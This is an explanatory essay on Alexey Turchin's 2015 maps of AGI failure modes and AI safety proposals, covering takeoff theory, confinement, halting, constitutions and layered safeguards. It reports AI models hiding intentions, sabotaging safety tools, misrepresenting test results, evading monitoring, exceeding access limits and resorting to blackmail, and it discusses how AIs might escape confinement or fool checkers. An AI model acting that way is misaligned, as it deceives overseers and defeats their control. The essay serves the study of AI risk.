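# Alexey Turchin's maps of AI failures and AI safety solutions

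## Who made the maps, and what they assume about AI

Alexey Turchin is a Russian writer and researcher on threats to human survival. In July 2015 he posted two large diagrams about artificial intelligence on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He posted the failures map, *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*, on 10 July. It sorts the ways advanced AI could destroy humanity by the stage of AI development at which each would occur. The solutions map, *AGI Safety Solutions Map*, followed on 21 July and sorts the proposals for making AI safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level.

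Turchin used the maps to argue that AI poses many separate dangers and that no single safety method will deal with all of them. He also believed that an exhaustive list helps people think. Both maps are based on a particular story of how AI will develop, and both belong to a larger project on human extinction.

### Turchin and the foundation

Turchin, born in 1973, has worked at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow since 2010, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, a short biography from a group that archives human knowledge in space. The Kurzweil Library's *Constructing a roadmap to immortality?* (2016), a notice for a London talk that April, says he studied physics and art history at Moscow State University. It also says he co-founded a Longevity Party in Russia in 2012, organised street actions for life extension and drafted legislation. Speakers usually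 supply such biographies themselves, so they are better evidence of how Turchin presents himself than of how much he achieved. His interest in extinction predates his job at the foundation, and by 2008 he was already working on a Russian-language book called *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*.

The foundation itself focuses on ageing. Mikhail Batin, a businessman and former regional politician, founded it in 2008, according to *Mikhail Batin*, his profile on the longevity site Lifespan.io. The introduction to *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, an interview with him on the same site, describes the original mission as supporting research into life-extension techniques. The foundation also ran Science Against Aging, an initiative to set up an integrated research programme on the mechanisms of ageing and find the money for it. Its scientific advisers included the British longevity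 advocate Aubrey de Grey and the Russian biochemist Vladimir Skulachev, according to Fight Aging!'s *Update on the Science Against Aging Initiative*. None of these accounts mentions AI risk or human extinction.

Turchin links the two subjects because the technologies that might extend life indefinitely could also end it for everybody, a theme of the London talk. A biographical note to Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists him as a vice president of the foundation, and he gave it as his affiliation in articles through 2019. By December 2023, when he wrote *No Theory for Old Man*, a paper on theories of ageing, he listed himself as a member of Open Longevity, a non-profit that Batin had co-founded.

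No available source shows that the foundation commissioned the two AI maps. Turchin posted them himself, wrote about them in the first person and kept the files on his own site, immortality-roadmap.com. The site's name is easy to confuse with a different set of diagrams that the foundation did commission, Art. Lebedev Studio's *Immortality Roadmap series of posters* (2014). Its seven posters cover routes to radical life extension, such as cryonics, nanomedicine and regenerative medicine. One is about artificial intelligence, but as a means of living longer. Turchin may well have drawn his AI maps while the foundation was paying his salary, but that would not mean the foundation commissioned them.

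### The series of 2015

The AI maps were the fourth and fifth in a series. The first, the prevention roadmap, was a diagram of ways to prevent human extinction. The second was a typology of extinction risks. Turchin collected about a hundred risks and sorted them by mechanism and by the historical period in which each could happen. He had the periodic table in mind and hoped that an orderly arrangement would help predict risks nobody had yet listed.

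The third map, *How to Survive the End of the Universe* (Turchin, 2015), extends well beyond the present century. Turchin wanted to show that unlimited survival is possible in principle, and hoped this would encourage people to invest in life extension and in preventing catastrophes. He later turned the map into an article of the same title.

Turchin showed the failures map to a LessWrong meetup in Moscow in June 2015 and posted it online a month later, calling it a draft. Earlier maps had almost doubled in content after publication, and he expected the same of this one. After the two AI maps, he posted others that autumn on life-extension methods and on the possibility that humans live in a simulation, and one in August 2016 on the risks of aliens.

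### How the prevention roadmap works

The roadmap is a sequence of fallback plans, a scheme Turchin traces to nuclear safety engineering. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe through means such as international control of dangerous technology, mutual monitoring by citizens, or a benevolent AI. Plan B is to survive one in bunkers, on remote islands, in converted submarines or in space colonies. Plan C, in case nobody survives, is to preserve information about humanity, perhaps in a capsule on the Moon, that a later civilisation might find and use to revive humans. Plan D consists of improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help. A separate group of "bad plans", which includes deliberate depopulation, would make a catastrophe more likely.

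The plans are lettered in causal order. Plan A acts closest to the root of the problem, so if it fails there is still time to try Plan B, whereas a society that starts with bunkers has given up its chance of prevention. Turchin's rule is to prepare all the plans at once and activate them one at a time. A second axis shows time, with each plan running from theory, through preparation and funding, to measures possible with today's technology, and then to measures that need future technology.

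In the 2018 article, Turchin also estimates the plans' chances of preventing a global catastrophe, assuming in each case that nobody carries out any other plan and that catastrophe is otherwise certain. He gives some version of Plan A a 10 percent chance, Plan B 1 percent and Plan C less than 0.01 percent. Even if Plans A and B were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be only about 11 percent. He offers no calculation for these figures and concedes that probability is hard to apply to unprecedented events, so they are best read as a statement of pessimism.

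The solutions map is an enlargement of one block of this roadmap. Turchin's post places it under "Creating Friendly AI", Plan A2. Friendly AI is the older name, from the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for advanced AI whose goals are good for humans. (The map also began as an illustration of a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015).)

The roadmap kept changing. An archived copy, which Turchin titled *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, is dated 2014 to 2017, and a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's site announced another version to go with the 2018 article. The archived copy therefore doesn't show exactly what the roadmap contained in July 2015. The copy's Friendly AI block runs from studying and promoting the theory, through practical work on narrow AI and on giving a machine human values, to a superintelligence that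 is the dominant force on Earth. One item in the block is a "full list of possible ways to create FAI", which is roughly what the solutions map is meant to be.

The change in numbering is more telling. In the archived copy, Friendly AI has become Plan A2.1, under the A2 heading "World takeover and strong global control". In the 2018 article, Turchin likewise classes a takeover by Friendly AI as a "revolutionary" method, alongside totalitarian world government, and notes that the idea is circular because the best instrument for preventing risks is itself the main risk. He adds that a world-governing AI allows only one attempt, because a hostile one would stop anybody from building a second. This largely explains why AI needed two maps of its own, one of failures and one of remedies.

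### The assumed path of AI progress

The failures map divides history into the time before an AI begins to improve itself, the time of its rise, and the time after it has taken over the world. Neither of the 2015 posts fully sets out the theory of AI progress behind that division. It appears in a later article, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Turchin and David Denkenberger, a researcher on global catastrophes. The article takes its baseline from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* and from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Turchin credits the same two works for many of the ideas in the failures map.

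In this baseline, AI systems grow steadily more powerful until one crosses the threshold of self-improvement, where it can increase its own abilities by changing its code or design. It then outperforms its rivals by many orders of magnitude and becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker with effective control of the world. The period in which it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond is called the takeoff.

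The idea of a threshold comes from Yudkowsky (2006), a chapter he circulated as a draft two years before it came out in a book. He argues that an AI that becomes more intelligent also becomes better at writing its own mental machinery, so each gain can lead to the next. He compares this with nuclear fission. In 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took weeks of labour, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had not foreseen the chain reaction, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

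Suppose that, as in a chain reaction, each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out, and one initial improvement yields 1/(1 − *k*) in total, or ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something such as hardware runs out. A small increase in *k* can therefore turn a system that improves a little into one that takes off.

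Bostrom's version replaces the threshold with a rate. The speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimisation power applied to it (roughly, the amount of skilled effort) divided by its recalcitrance (how strongly it resists improvement):

dI/dt = O/R

At first human engineers supply most of O. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so O rises along with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential, and if R rises in step with I, growth is only linear. Bostrom expects R to fall and concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of this chapter for an online reading group, calls the argument one of the most controversial in the book and disagrees with it.

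A fast takeoff produces a ruler of the world only if the leader uses its advantage to keep everyone else from catching up. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes this as a plausible result of a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. His singleton could be a machine, a tyrant or a democratic world republic, as long as it could block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. He sees benefits, such as an end to arms races. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no outside power remains to correct the mistake.

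Many researchers reject the idea of one project leaving all the others behind. Kokotajlo (2019), writing for the research group AI Impacts, paraphrased their argument that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project could hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect growth to look more like the Industrial Revolution, continuous and spread over many factions by trade and theft, with coalitions forming against any front-runner. The threshold for self-improvement has also become less distinct. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing nearly all the work of AI design to AI doing most of it. If self-improvement comes in degrees like this, the sharp line between an AI that has not begun it and one that has is partly there to make the maps easier to draw.

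Turchin and Denkenberger write that other scenarios are possible, depending on how many AIs there are, how far they cooperate and how fast they improve. They use the single winner as the baseline for comparing the rest. I think that is fair, but it skews the maps toward that case. Someone who expects many AIs of similar strength will care most about conflict and competition between them, and less about the hidden goals of one winner.

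### Confinement, value learning and the AI Nanny

Three proposals recur in both maps. One is confinement, or boxing, which means cutting an AI off from the world except through narrow channels, such as answering typed questions. But an AI has to influence somebody to be useful, and a clever one might persuade its keepers to let it out.

Value learning means having an AI infer what humans value from what they do and say, instead of giving it a fixed goal. It is attractive because nobody has written human values down completely. The AI may still infer them wrongly.

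In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny, a limited AI that could watch over the world and delay more dangerous AI until people understood it better. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, define it as a global control system that does not improve itself and can prevent the creation of dangerous AIs. They call it a global solution because it covers every AI on Earth, whereas boxing is a local solution that makes one system safe but doesn't stop other laboratories from building dangerous ones. Turchin's idea of the Nanny seems to have shifted. The archived roadmap lists it under superintelligent AI, but in the 2018 article on prevention he wanted a narrow system, well short of superintelligence, working for a strengthened United Nations.

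## The failures map: different dangers at different stages of AI

In *A Map*, Turchin argues that AI could wipe out humanity at four points in its development. An AI might cause a catastrophe before it starts to improve itself, though he thought this unlikely. During its takeoff, it might cause one while breaking out of confinement. Once it rules the world, it might pursue plainly hostile goals, or goals that its makers meant to be kind but got wrong. A ruling AI might also halt, because of a technical fault or an insoluble philosophical problem, and leave behind a world that depends on it.

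Turchin's post explains only three ideas from the diagram at any length: whether bad goals or self-improvement will come first, why an AI might halt, and why it might doubt its own existence. The 2018 article he wrote with Denkenberger revised the scheme and is the better source for detailed scenarios at each stage.

### What the 2018 article changed

Turchin and Denkenberger kept the sequence of stages but changed the emphasis. Disaster before self-improvement became one of their main worries, because it was closer in time and few people were studying it. They now called late halting unlikely. They expected the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI, or a group of them, holds global power.

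They also added a second dimension, the cause of the disaster. Their table has eight rows for levels of AI, running from the narrow systems of 2018, which handled one kind of task, to an AI spread across the galaxy. Its ten columns cover human error, terrorism and reckless profit-seeking, then faults in the AI and several kinds of mismatch between its goals and human ones. The remaining columns are for disasters that arise between many agents, or with no agent to blame. In shortened form, with a few of the examples, it looks like this:

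| Level of AI | Humans cause it | The AI's faults or goals cause it | Many agents cause it together | No agent causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Accident in critical infrastructure | Ransomware that improves itself | An economy that no longer needs people | A superaddictive drug |
| Young AI | – | AI kills humans to gain world power | Robots replace humans | Simulations without feelings replace humans |
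| Mature AI | – | Paperclip maximiser; AI halting | Cold war between two AIs | An ignorant AI |

An AI's power grows with time, so the row roughly shows how long people have to prepare. The column shows where to aim prevention. Better operator training might prevent an infrastructure accident, but it would do nothing about an arms race. Each side in an arms race acts sensibly given what the others are doing, so preventing one takes rules that apply to everyone at once.

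Only about two dozen of the eighty cells contain an example. Turchin and Denkenberger write that the table helped them identify overlooked risks, but they don't say which cells are empty because nobody has thought of an example and which because no example is possible. They also leave the relative probability of the risks to future work. The several dozen scenarios show that the dangers are varied, but one row could account for nearly all of the probability.

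### From narrow AI to a ruler of the world

At the narrow stage, Turchin and Denkenberger worry mainly about malicious software with enough AI to adapt to many kinds of machine. They doubt that such software would cause extinction if it affected only one area, such as cars or power stations. Extinction would take many attacks at once, or one that reached almost every computerised system. They also describe a slower route, in which human labour loses its value and people dwindle over about a century into something like an endangered species. They compare this to ecology, where a shrinking niche and strong competitors threaten a species more than predators do. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help at this stage, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people who use it.

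The "young AI" stage is the article's main addition. A young AI is somewhat more capable than most humans and is already improving itself, but it is short of time because its owners may switch it off and rivals may overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that its final goals would barely affect its behavior at this stage, because an AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted human happiness would both need to survive and gain power first.

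The failures map implies that a weaker AI may be more lethal than a stronger one. A young AI might stage a catastrophe to win its release or to stop rival projects, and it would tend to choose brutal means because it would lack the time and skill for anything subtle. An AI with much better technology could probably take over without killing anyone.

After a takeover, the danger depends largely on the AI's goals. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Turchin and Denkenberger think a ruling AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers supposed, because it may have reasons to keep them alive. It could still kill them through neglect, for instance by building a structure around the Sun that leaves the Earth in the dark. An AI with kind intentions could also be dangerous. If it measured happiness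 by counting smiles, it might fill the universe with printed smiles. Two benevolent AIs might go to war if one cared only about humans and the other about all living things.

If the ruling AI halts, everything it runs may halt too, including vital infrastructure and the defences against other AIs. Robots it used to supervise might keep running and develop dangerous behaviour.

### Catching bad goals early

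Turchin's first argument concerns a chicken-and-egg problem, whether an AI will acquire bad goals or begin improving itself first. Following Goertzel, he thinks the bad goals will come first, leaving a short period in which the AI is too weak to hide them and people can switch it off. Later that July he gave the example of an AI with an IQ of 50 that starts to improve itself without permission and reaches 90. It would still be less intelligent than the average person, and outsiders could see what it was doing. He compares it to a ballistic missile, which is most vulnerable just after launch.

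He also raised the objection that many goals are harmless on a small scale but deadly on a large one. A thousand paperclips are useful, a trillion are useless, and 10³⁰ are an existential risk. At a gram each, 10³⁰ paperclips would weigh about as much as 170 Earths. The goal stays the same throughout, so there is no moment when someone could notice it turning bad. I don't see how anyone who relies only on watching for bad goals can get around this.

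The argument also depends on somebody watching closely enough, and there is now some evidence on that point. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report by the American company that makes the Claude models, describes Claude working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. In one of them, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website marked the tip as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

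Anthropic found the tip only on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip is poor evidence of bad goals, because the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, its instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was only producing sample content. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the model tried to hide the tip, and Anthropic still took more than two months to notice it, which would be far too slow in a takeoff lasting weeks.

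Harm can also come without bad goals, which casts doubt on the idea that bad goals come first. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. In a follow-up that September, Anthropic blamed two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it pursued its task narrowly and recklessly. This looks rather like Turchin's paperclip objection. Determination to finish a job, though welcome in an agent that can only edit one file, becomes dangerous when the agent can reach other people's computers.

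Concealment has arrived early, though in a clumsy form. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2 percent contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2 percent contained severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had actually deleted one that was failing. It had mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, so anyone who read that would have caught it.

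A more deliberate case came from a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained on real coding environments began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. The researchers found out, which supports Turchin. But the model was already hiding things at a stage when Turchin would expect it to be too weak to do so effectively. A single IQ score is misleading because an AI can be good at deceiving people long before it is good at everything else.

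Developers could set up tests instead of waiting for accidents, provided that models behave the same way when they recognise a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked its recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

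*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real situations. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The test results were therefore a distorted guide to how the models behaved elsewhere, though not simply because the models were behaving well for the examiners.

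Early detection sometimes works. After models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, Anthropic reported substantial progress in reducing the misbehaviour in those same tests. The record supports a weaker claim than Turchin's, that some bad conduct shows up while people can still correct it. Turchin and Denkenberger's own account of young AI further weakens the argument, because if good and bad systems act alike, their behaviour can hardly reveal their goals. Unauthorised self-improvement would be a better warning sign, because people could recognise it without knowing the AI's goals.

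### AI halting and philosophical landmines

Turchin took the idea of AI halting from a Russian-language blog called hitthelimit. Its author suggested that every sufficiently complex AI eventually stops, and that this might explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. In Turchin's simplified version, a self-improving AI becomes able to solve any problem in a finite time, so it eventually achieves its goals and has nothing left to do. One objection is that many goals, such as keeping people alive, never end. Turchin replies that the AI might find a way to secure such a goal for the future and then stop, which would not endanger anyone if the goal was good.

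His more philosophical argument starts from the premise that no description of the world, however complete, can establish what anyone should do. Humans act anyway because of pain, instinct and emotion, which logic cannot remove. An AI that can edit its own code has no such protection. It may conclude that its goals are arbitrary and that stopping is the best way to carry out a meaningless task.

That last step doesn't follow. If no goal can be derived from facts, neither can the goal of stopping or a preference for not wasting effort. An AI that already has a goal has a reason to act, and halting would usually be a bad way to achieve that goal. Similarly, a person can accept that their taste for music has no logical foundation and keep listening to music.

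The argument from self-doubt starts with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no inner experience. Some philosophers argue that such beings are impossible. Turchin suggests that an AI using the same logic might be unable to tell whether it really exists or is only a possibility, since its calculations would come out the same either way. It might then halt, or turn humans into zombies. But if the calculations come out the same, the doubt gives the AI no reason to change what it does, because its actions matter only if it exists.

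In their 2018 article, Turchin and Denkenberger also cite Alan Turing's halting problem and infer that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. This support is weaker than it looks, because Turing proved only that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Programmers can still tell whether many particular programs will stop.

A more concrete way an AI could halt is reward hacking, in which it tampers with the measure of its own success. Turchin and Denkenberger's example is Eurisko, an early self-improving program in which one rule interfered with the program's internal measure of value. An AI that could set its score to the maximum might stop all outside activity. Or it might keep building memory to hold a bigger number, which would endanger everyone else.

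Turchin also hoped to use halting as a defence. A "philosophical landmine" is a problem that people give to a dangerous AI with a much harder problem hidden inside it, such as a mathematical paradox or a proof that the AI exists. The AI would get stuck on the hidden problem and stop. One reader replied that such landmines already catch people, citing Isaac Newton's work on the Trinity, and advised spending less time on a problem the longer it goes unsolved. A computer could follow that rule more easily than a person could, since a time limit is simple to program. And if a landmine did stop an AI that was running the world, it would cause the same collapse that makes halting dangerous.

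### Seven days between rivals

Whether there is one ruling AI or several depends partly on how close together the projects succeed. Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI and that all of them would succeed within two years of each other, at evenly spaced dates. That gives a gap of about seven days between successes. They thought this might be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive lead, since it would have to test each new version of itself. Several AIs would then take off at once, with chaotic results.

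The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that finishing times are evenly spaced. They may well bunch in the middle, with a few teams far ahead and a few far behind. Suppose the 100 dates follow a bell curve, with two years on average between the first and the last. One hundred draws from such a curve span about five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 146 days. The two leaders are on average 0.36 standard deviations apart, or about 52 days, which is seven times the original estimate.

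The number of teams matters just as much. Turchin and Denkenberger counted only about ten main players, and ten evenly spaced teams would be 73 days apart. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes AGI as the work of "a handful of massive private companies". With five companies, the gap would be 146 days. In the article's terms, a hard takeoff gives one AI control of the world in weeks or months, so a lead of that length might be enough. The same method can therefore predict either several rivals or a single winner, depending on the numbers used.

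There are also reasons to expect a close finish. Turchin and Denkenberger point to the telephone patent and the race to bring back samples from the Moon, where rivals were only hours apart, and argue that the first to move provokes the others to launch before they are ready. They picked both examples because the finish was close, so the cases don't show how often close finishes happen. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of 2026, both disclosed that their models had reached real-world systems during safety tests. This is consistent with a close race, but one of the Anthropic models was an internal research system, and outsiders cannot measure a lead that depends on unreleased models.

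### Early dangers that now have a literature

Turchin and Denkenberger complained in 2018 that researchers were neglecting the early stages. That is much less true now. Their scenario of robots slowly replacing people is closely related to work that existed by 2025 on gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and government little by little, without any AI seizing power. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, includes human disempowerment among the possible catastrophes from AI. It also lists dictatorships that use AI to become more repressive and last longer, much like the "computer totalitarianism" of the 2018 article.

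The studies of coding agents and the incident reports of 2026 cover part of the range between narrow and young AI. They describe systems that evade monitoring and get around restrictions, but not systems fighting for their own survival. They also support the article's practical claim that aligning an AI's goals with human values would not be enough to deal with the early dangers. As Bot Mutiny notes, Anthropic acknowledged in its October disclosure that alignment training alone was not yet sufficient and said it was moving its internal agents to infrastructure with strong containment.

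## The solutions map: many partial measures instead of one answer

Before Turchin drew his map of remedies, Sotala and Yampolskiy collected and assessed several dozen proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They thank Turchin, among others, for commenting on it. They divide the proposals by where the control comes from. Societal proposals change what people do, for instance by regulating or banning AI research. External constraints, such as confinement, restrict an AI from outside. Internal constraints work through the AI's design, especially its goals.

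Turchin kept these classes and added three more: using AI to create safe AI, multi-level solutions that combine several methods in one system, and a "meta-level" of general requirements that any theory of AI safety should meet. These additions partly regrouped existing ideas, since Sotala and Yampolskiy had already described a plan by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to have tightly limited AIs help design more capable ones.

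Turchin also divided the proposals into simple and complex ones. People already know how to carry out the simple ones, such as not creating any AI, but he thought most of them were weak. The complex ones could work much better, but they need long research and new mathematics and may not be ready in time. A complex method's overall chance of success is the chance that it works multiplied by the chance that it is ready in time. If those are 50 percent and 2 percent, the overall chance is 1 percent, the same as for a crude measure that is available today and has a 1 percent chance of working.

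### Ratings without reasons

Turchin also rated the entries "No", "May be" (about 1 percent), "Marginal" or "Promising". The ratings come from a version of the diagram that mentions OpenAI, which was announced in December 2015, so they may differ from what readers saw that July. Five entries appear to be rated "Promising": preventing self-improvement, an AI constitution, AI as the next step in human evolution, value learning, and multilevel safe AGI. In his post, Turchin doesn't give reasons for individual ratings or explain whether they include the chance that a method will be ready in time.

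Turchin agrees with Sotala and Yampolskiy that value learning would be the most reliable long-term approach if anyone could make it work. In one version, the AI starts with many possible descriptions of what people want, each with a probability, and looks for the ones that best match human preferences. But people's wants conflict. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and behaviour alone doesn't show which wish an AI should serve.

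Turchin's top five omits confinement, Oracle AI and formval verification, though Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended work on each. They saw confinement as a first line of defence and wanted cheap, ready-made software for it, because a team that produced AGI unexpectedly might have taken few other precautions. They also feared confinement would give such teams a false sense of security.

An Oracle AI only answers questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it could be a step toward safe AIs that act freely, but that its owners would be tempted to let it act for itself. In high-speed trading, for instance, a program that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could prove that a change to an AI's code would preserve its respect for human values, but they saw no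 other way to become highly confident that a system is safe.

Part of this disagreement may arise because one label covers both whether a measure helps and whether it is a complete solution. Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended confinement and oracles for the medium term but said that neither solves the whole problem, because other people could still build unsafe AIs. If Turchin was rating each entry as a complete solution, low marks for these two make sense. But then value learning should lose marks for the same reason, unless the AI that learns the right values also takes over the world. This happens in Turchin's baseline story, which may explain value learning's rating.

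The entry on AI as the next step in human evolution is harder to compare. If it means merging people with machines, Sotala and Yampolskiy cautiously favoured it. They thought that running human minds on computers might provide more time, but that purely artificial minds would probably overtake them.

### Limiting self-improvement

IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, reprinted an edited version of Turchin's post that lists five "novel contributions": catching bad goals early, philosophical landmines, limits on self-improvement, an AI constitution and multilayer protection. The idea of limiting self-improvement was not entirely new. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already described a proposal by Goertzel and Joel Pitt to slow an AI's self-improvement, perhaps by making it consult extensively with humans and other AIs.

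Turchin's own contribution is a comparison with a nuclear reactor, where operators regulate a chain reaction instead of preventing it. For an AI, that would mean keeping *k*, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, below 1. Small errors matter near that limit, because a rise in *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the total improvement ten times larger.

Reactor operators manage this partly because a little under 1 percent of the neutrons in uranium fuel emerge late, typically by seconds. Operators run the reactor so that the chain reaction can't sustain itself without these delayed neutrons, which slows its response enough for control rods to work. An AI's loop would need a similar delay, which could come from human review or from the time it takes to train a new model or make new chips. Operators can also count neutrons, but nobody has a comparable instrument for an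 AI's *k*.

Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AI might treat the limit as another obstacle to its goals. Even an AI reluctant to improve quickly could build a copy of itself without that reluctance. They still think such limits could help control less sophisticated systems.

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. The loop that Turchin wanted to regulate therefore runs through whole companies, where people and models build the next model together, so there is no single program to fit with a control rod. A company could still require human approval between one generation and the next, or restrict its models' unsupervised research. Competitors that didn't do the same would gain on it, so these limits work best when every company adopts them.

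### A constitution checked in advance

Turchin suggested that an AI constitution could use existing law as a ready-made description of human values. He also suggested writing a large code of rules, far more complex than Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Before anyone used the code, a specialised AI would examine it only for ways that applying the rules could go wrong.

A machine checker makes sense because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Three laws form three pairs that might contradict each other, while a thousand rules form 499,500. Some conflicts will appear only when three or more rules apply at once.

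However, the law is a poor guide to what people value, because it mostly limits conduct and depends on judges to interpret it sensibly. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a clever AI could respect everybody's property rights and still ruin people by selling them addictive substances or talking them into bad trades. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model has to build a secure chat application without attacking any software. The model works around a vulnerability without exploiting it, but the workaround may show others where the flaw is.

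Checking the rules in advance would catch such cases only if the checker had a good enough model of the world. Cryptographers have had this problem for years. They proved many communication protocols secure, but attackers broke real implementations because the proofs rested on assumptions that didn't hold in practice. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, has the same limitation, because its guarantees hold only if the specification and the model are right.

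AI companies now write constitutions, but they use them differently from how Turchin proposed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a training method in which one AI gives feedback on another's answers, guided by human-written principles. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 and publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a comparable document called the Model Spec. Turchin's rules would bind the AI from the start, whereas a company's principles affect a model only as far as the training succeeds. Claude's attempts to get around access restrictions in 2026 show that it doesn't always succeed. Turchin was right that developers would want long written codes, but the thorough check before use that he proposed to make them dependable is still mostly missing.

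### Whether weak layers add up to a strong one

Multilayer protection is Turchin's most ambitious proposal and the closest he comes to an overall design. He conceded that piling up weak methods doesn't make them strong, but argued that different kinds of protection can make up for one another's weaknesses, as they do in a child's upbringing. The child learns from example and from rules, comes to understand why the rules matter, and also knows that the police and the neighbours are watching, so the child grows into a person who obeys the law both out of desire and out of prudence.

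In the AI version, the core is a set of unchangeable rules. Around it is a human emulation, a computer model of a human mind, which makes the high-level decisions and hands complex tasks to narrow AI tools. A separate emulation acts as a conscience and checks whether the decisions are ethical. The system first tests its decisions in several levels of virtual reality. It can improve itself only a little, for example to an IQ of 300 rather than a million. Turchin would limit its responsibilities to preventing global risks, death, war and violence. He wouldn't trust it to prevent suffering because he thought that was too ethically delicate.

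How well this would work depends on whether the layers tend to fail together. Dung and Mai imagine ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

Even a small overlap in the layers' weaknesses makes the whole system much more likely to fail. Suppose that each of the ten layers still fails in 10 percent of cases, but one failure in ten comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once. The whole system then fails about 1 percent of the time, which is 100 million times as often as if the layers were independent. Adding an eleventh layer with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

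Turchin's design also has fewer backups than it seems to, because the narrow tools do the work but don't check it. Only the core rules, the conscience and the simulated tests can stop a bad decision. Even if each failed independently 10 percent of the time, one bad decision in a thousand would get through.

The conscience is the most doubtful of these checks because it is one human emulation judging another. If both were copied from the same person, or by the same faulty method, they might share a blind spot. Nobody can build such emulations yet, but people do use AI models to check other models, and the evidence there is discouraging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the errors of 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

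The same thing happens with software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 48 programs from one specification. Many of the programs failed in the same places. A developer who used similar models to write, defend and test a program would therefore have less protection than if the three stages failed independently.

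Turchin's idea could still work, because some of his layers depend on different things. For example, a limit on what the system is responsible for can work even when its moral judgement is bad. Dung and Mai argue that a method with unusual weaknesses is often a better research priority than a more dependable one that fails in the same conditions as everything else. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing, and tentatively found many shared weaknesses but also notable differences.

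Two of the shared weaknesses on their list apply directly to Turchin's design. The first is that a system's ability might jump suddenly. If it became far more intelligent than its checkers, it might fool the conscience and recognise the simulation at the same time, so most of the other layers depend on the IQ limit holding. The second is that running each decision past a conscience and through several simulations would be slow, and a developer in a hurry might remove all of these layers together.

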